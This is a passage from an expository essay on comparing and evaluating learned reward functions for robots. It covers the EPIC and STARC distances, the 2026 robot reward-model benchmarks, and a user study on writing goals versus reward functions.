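Accuracy depends on which comparisons are in the test. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) instead compares a learned reward directly with the true one. It also raises two objections to the usual check, which is to train a robot on the learned reward and watch what it does. The robot may do badly because the training failed, even though the reward is right, and it may do well even though the reward is wrong. For example, suppose a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the robot has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. It correctly goes to A when it can, but if A is out of reach, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

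Subtracting one reward function from another is not a good way to compare them, because rewards that differ only in scale lead to the same behavior, as in the island example. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out the reverse problem in *STARC*. Two rewards with tiny values and opposite signs are almost identical as numbers, but they rank policies in opposite orders.

Gleave and colleagues' distance, called EPIC, therefore ignores scale. It also ignores potential shaping, which adds

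γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any score for states. For the coffee robot, let Φ be minus the distance to the table in meters, and ignore the discount γ. The robot then earns 1 for every meter it gets closer and loses 1 for every meter it backs away. All runs that start 3 meters away and reach the table get the same 3 extra points, however much the robot wanders. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are best, so a distance that counted it would report differences that don't matter.

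EPIC removes shaping by replacing each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are random states, A is a random action and E is the average over them. Any shaping bonus for arriving at s′ reappears as a penalty for leaving it, so the first term in the brackets cancels the bonus. The other two terms cancel the effect of s and any constant. The distance between two rewards is then

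√((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between their converted values over a chosen set of movements, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation and 1 for a perfectly negative one. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, this makes EPIC a "pseudometric" rather than a true metric, because two functions with different values can be at distance zero.

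EPIC can hide an error about tilt in the same way that accuracy does. For simplicity, suppose each coffee run is a single step, so there is no shaping to remove. The true rewards of A, B and C are 8.1, 8.3 and −0.8, and the reward without tilt gives them 9.0, 8.6 and −0.8. The correlation is 0.998, so the distance is only 0.03. Without C, the two rewards rank the remaining runs in opposite orders, and the distance is 1, the largest possible, though with only two runs it has to be 0 or 1. If delivery were worth 100 instead of 10 in both rewards, the distance over all three runs would shrink to 0.003.

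### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a robot with the best policy for the learned reward loses at most

16K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ)

of the true reward, compared with the best policy for the true reward R. Here D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true rewards. K depends on how well the coverage distribution includes the movements that the two policies make. If a policy makes some movement 1,000 times as often as it appears there, K has to be at least 1,000.

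Unlike watching the robot, this bound also applies to environments where nobody has tested the robot, provided that the coverage is good enough. But the bound is loose. Under the same conditions, the results of two policies can differ by at most 2K‖R‖₂/(1 − γ) anyway, so the theorem adds nothing once D reaches 1/8.

The bound also limits only the total loss. Choosing A instead of B loses 0.2 out of 8.3, which would count as nearly perfect, just as a robot with a badly tilted cup counted as aligned under a tolerance of 1.

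EPIC draws its random states independently, so it includes jumps that no robot could make, such as a cup moving from a shelf to a table in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that the learned reward is inaccurate for these jumps because they are outside its training data.

STARC, a family of distances between rewards from Skalse and colleagues, takes into account what actions actually lead to. It ignores differences in scale, shaping and how a reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes. Suppose a push leaves a cup upright half the time and knocks it over half the time. Rewards of 10 and 0 for these outcomes have the same average as 5 and 5, so both versions rank all policies the same way. To compare two rewards, STARC converts each to a standard form that removes differences in shaping and in division among outcomes, rescales both to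 a standard size and measures the distance between them.

STARC distances give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimizing the wrong reward, so a small distance guarantees a small loss and a large distance means a large loss is possible. The guarantee covers every pair of policies, so it also applies to a robot that improves without becoming optimal. Any other distance with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

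However, these results hold for only one environment. On a stickier table, where the same push knocks the cup over 80% of the time, the first version of the reward averages 2 and the second still averages 5. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance between rewards can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment, because if a robot's actions make no difference to what happens, all policies do equally well, however wrong the reward is.

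Both methods need a true reward as the standard. An engineer can often write one for a goal, such as 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody has one for style, which is why the robot is learning from people. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, because a large cluster of similar ones is more likely to be correct. This is reasonable when the methods make independent mistakes, but if none of them has a feature for tilt, they may all learn similar rewards that are wrong.

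A distance between rewards could still reveal a conflict in one person's feedback, for example between a reward learned from their driving and one learned from their choices as a passenger. It would not show which reward the car should use.

### What the robot benchmarks of 2026 score

A general-purpose reward model scores a robot's attempt at a task, using a video of the robot and a written instruction. Three teams published such models in early 2026. Their tests mostly concern whether the robot completed the task.

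*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) scores each attempt from 1 to 5. A 3 means good progress but a violation of major requirements, a 4 means one minor requirement is unmet, and a 5 means all requirements are satisfied. All five definitions refer to the final state. A jerky delivery therefore gets the same 5 as a smooth one, unless the jerking left a visible spill.

More failures were made from successful videos by changing the instruction or cutting off the end. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure when the instruction is to clean the pot. This trains a model to pay attention to the task, but the robot's movement is the same in the success and the failure.

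Of 22 models tested on 2,831 episodes that people had checked, the best was one of the paper's own, which was off by an average of 0.665 points. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.691 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained for robotics, by 0.906. In simulation, more accurate reward models led to more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83. On a real arm, training with the paper's model raised success at moving a toy monkey from 5% to 50%, and at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%. When a person judged success instead, the robot reached 75% and 90%. These results are good evidence that the benchmark predicts task success, but they don't show whether it predicts anything about how the robot moves.

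In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe the model that later scored the wrong drawers so highly. They trained it on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, mainly to predict how far along the task is at each moment and which of two videos shows more progress. In a successful demonstration, the progress target simply rises from 0 to 1 with time, so a careful run and a careless one have the same target.

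Robometer's comparisons leave out much of the movement because the model gets only eight frames from each video, however long the run. For a ten-second run, that is about one frame every 1.4 seconds, so a jerk between two frames may not show up. Liang and colleagues fixed the number so that the model couldn't use a video's length as a sign of quality. That makes sense for judging progress, but it removes information that someone who cares about speed would need.

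In the main ranking test, the model must order failed, suboptimal and successful runs of the same task. Robometer scored about 0.65 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance, or more than 80% of pairs in the right order if there are no ties. The best RoboReward model scored 0.50. In one suboptimal run, the robot drops a marker before reaching the pen holder, so even the "suboptimal" label can depend on what the robot achieved.

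The training data and tests partly cover manner. The data include 83 trajectories from MotIF, a dataset with instructions such as "stir 3 times," and in one test task the robot must place a computer mouse while avoiding another object. Liang and colleagues also found that a robot trained with Robometer's scores learned to avoid collisions as its success rate rose from 20% to 85%. A progress score can improve movement when bad movement interferes with the task, but it does not reward the robot for fixing a habit that is merely unpleasant. They also note that a video-based model cannot directly measure contact forces, so a gripper could squeeze a paper cup too hard without losing points until the cup visibly buckled.

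*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing vision-language model without further training. The model is given the video and the statement that the robot completed the instruction, and the score is the probability it assigns to the word "True". The paper's benchmark contains 130 real-world tasks on four kinds of robot. On 497 successful episodes, the order of the scores had an average correlation of 0.942 with the order of the frames, compared with 0.858 for Robometer. For telling 150 successes from 129 failures, the best version of TOPReward scored 0.965 and Robometer 0.930, where 1 means that every success gets a higher score than every failure.

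Chen and colleagues warn that the first of these measures captures only order in time, so a clock would score a perfect 1. They therefore also paired successful videos with instructions for other tasks. The average log-probability of "True" fell from −1.68 to −5.04, equivalent to a drop from about 19% to 0.6%, so the scores do depend on the task.

The same test would work for manner. Researchers could pair a video of a gentle delivery with "carry the cup gently" and then with "carry the cup roughly," and check whether the score falls. They could also have people compare pairs of successful runs, then report the model's accuracy on those pairs alone. Li and colleagues already evaluate robots in a similar way on household tasks, with separate figures for completing the task and for satisfying the preference.

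### People prefer to state goals, but write rewards as well

If benchmarks can use a true reward only when someone has written one, it matters how well people can write reward functions. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, compared goals with reward functions in a study of 30 people, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. Half wrote specifications, and the other half predicted what a robot would do when given one. Everyone worked with both goals and reward functions on three tasks: moving a suitcase, stacking blocks, and driving a passenger in a car that also needed charging.

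The writers watched a video and tried to write a specification that would produce the same behavior. A goal listed facts that should be true at the end. A reward function assigned points for taking a particular action while a fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

They strongly preferred goals. Of the 15 writers, 13 found goals easier and 11 found them more intuitive. Reward functions took about 80% longer to write and had a higher workload rating, 12.7 out of 20 compared with 9.4. But the writers were no better at goals:

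| Task | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Writing (15 people, three tasks) | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Writing, after clearer videos (5 people, three tasks) | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Writing, with points for facts alone (15 people, one task) | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Predicting (15 people, three tasks) | 93.3% | 91.1% |

The figure for goals in the first row is low because many writers listed intermediate steps along with the final result. They might include "the robot is holding the suitcase," although the robot had put it down by the end, so no final state could satisfy the whole list. A reward function, by contrast, can give points for a step along the way. In the second study, the videos showed which facts stopped being true, and the difference between goals and reward functions nearly disappeared.

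The scoring also slightly favored reward functions. An incomplete goal counted as wrong, but a reward function that allowed several best behaviors, including the one in the video, counted as correct. Without those cases, reward functions would score 37.8% in the first row, still about twice the score for goals.

Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts are equally capable with the two formats, which fits the other three rows, but about a third of the specifications were wrong even in the easier versions. Each task had only six or seven facts, and nothing happened by chance. The facts described what the robot was holding or had done, not how smoothly it moved. A person who can award 50 points for a delivered suitcase may not know how many to subtract for a jerky movement.

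The high prediction scores are limited evidence that people can validate a specification, because participants only had to pick one of three videos. Validation is closer to judging *every* plan that a specification allows, and Siu and colleagues' participants did much worse at that.

### One framework or separate evidence

A specification can be impossible to meet as a whole even when each part passes its own check. Suppose a person wants the coffee within 12 seconds and with a tilt of at most 0.15. Run A meets the time limit at 10 seconds, and run B meets the tilt limit at 0.1. An engineer who tested the limits separately would find that the robot can meet each one, but no recorded run meets both.

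*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop of the UK's research program on trustworthy autonomous systems, makes a version of the best argument for a common framework. The paper argues that specifications should describe each aspect of a system in terms natural to the experts in that area. The underlying verification framework should then "connect all these domain abstractions" so that engineers can analyze how they interact.

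In one of their examples, a self-driving car has to get through a market square full of people who wander across the road. Waiting until the way is completely clear is safest, but creeping forward makes the car more likely to get through. A rule about movement can thus prevent the car from reaching its goal, and checking the rule and the destination separately would not reveal this conflict. Chou and colleagues' search for lower-cost plans already connects two levels by using the cost of the movement to test the rules of the task.

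Much of the case for keeping the evidence separate comes from the same roadmap. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that people may not accept an autonomous system as trustworthy even if it follows every rule. They also write that social specifications rest on shared assumptions that are hard to unify, and that much of the value of discussing them comes from the differences. Some rules about movement are also hard to formalize. The UK Highway Code tells drivers to move back to the left as soon as they can after overtaking "but do not cut in," and learners need practice to learn what that means.

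Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, recommend combining consistent evidence from several methods, such as formal proofs and tests. They note that methods for checking that a system works correctly are fairly mature, while qualities such as fairness still lack robust measures. The same is largely true of how comfortable people find a robot's movement. A proof that the coffee arrives and ratings of how the robot carried it are different kinds of evidence, and averaging them would bring back the problem with the 95%.

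The two positions are compatible if the common framework looks for conflicts instead of producing a single score. Engineers could keep a separate result for each level and then test all the requirements on the same runs. That would reveal the conflict between the 12-second requirement and the tilt limit of 0.15. Someone would still have to ask the person who drinks the coffee whether 0.15 is the right limit, because connecting specifications is a form of verification and would not show this.
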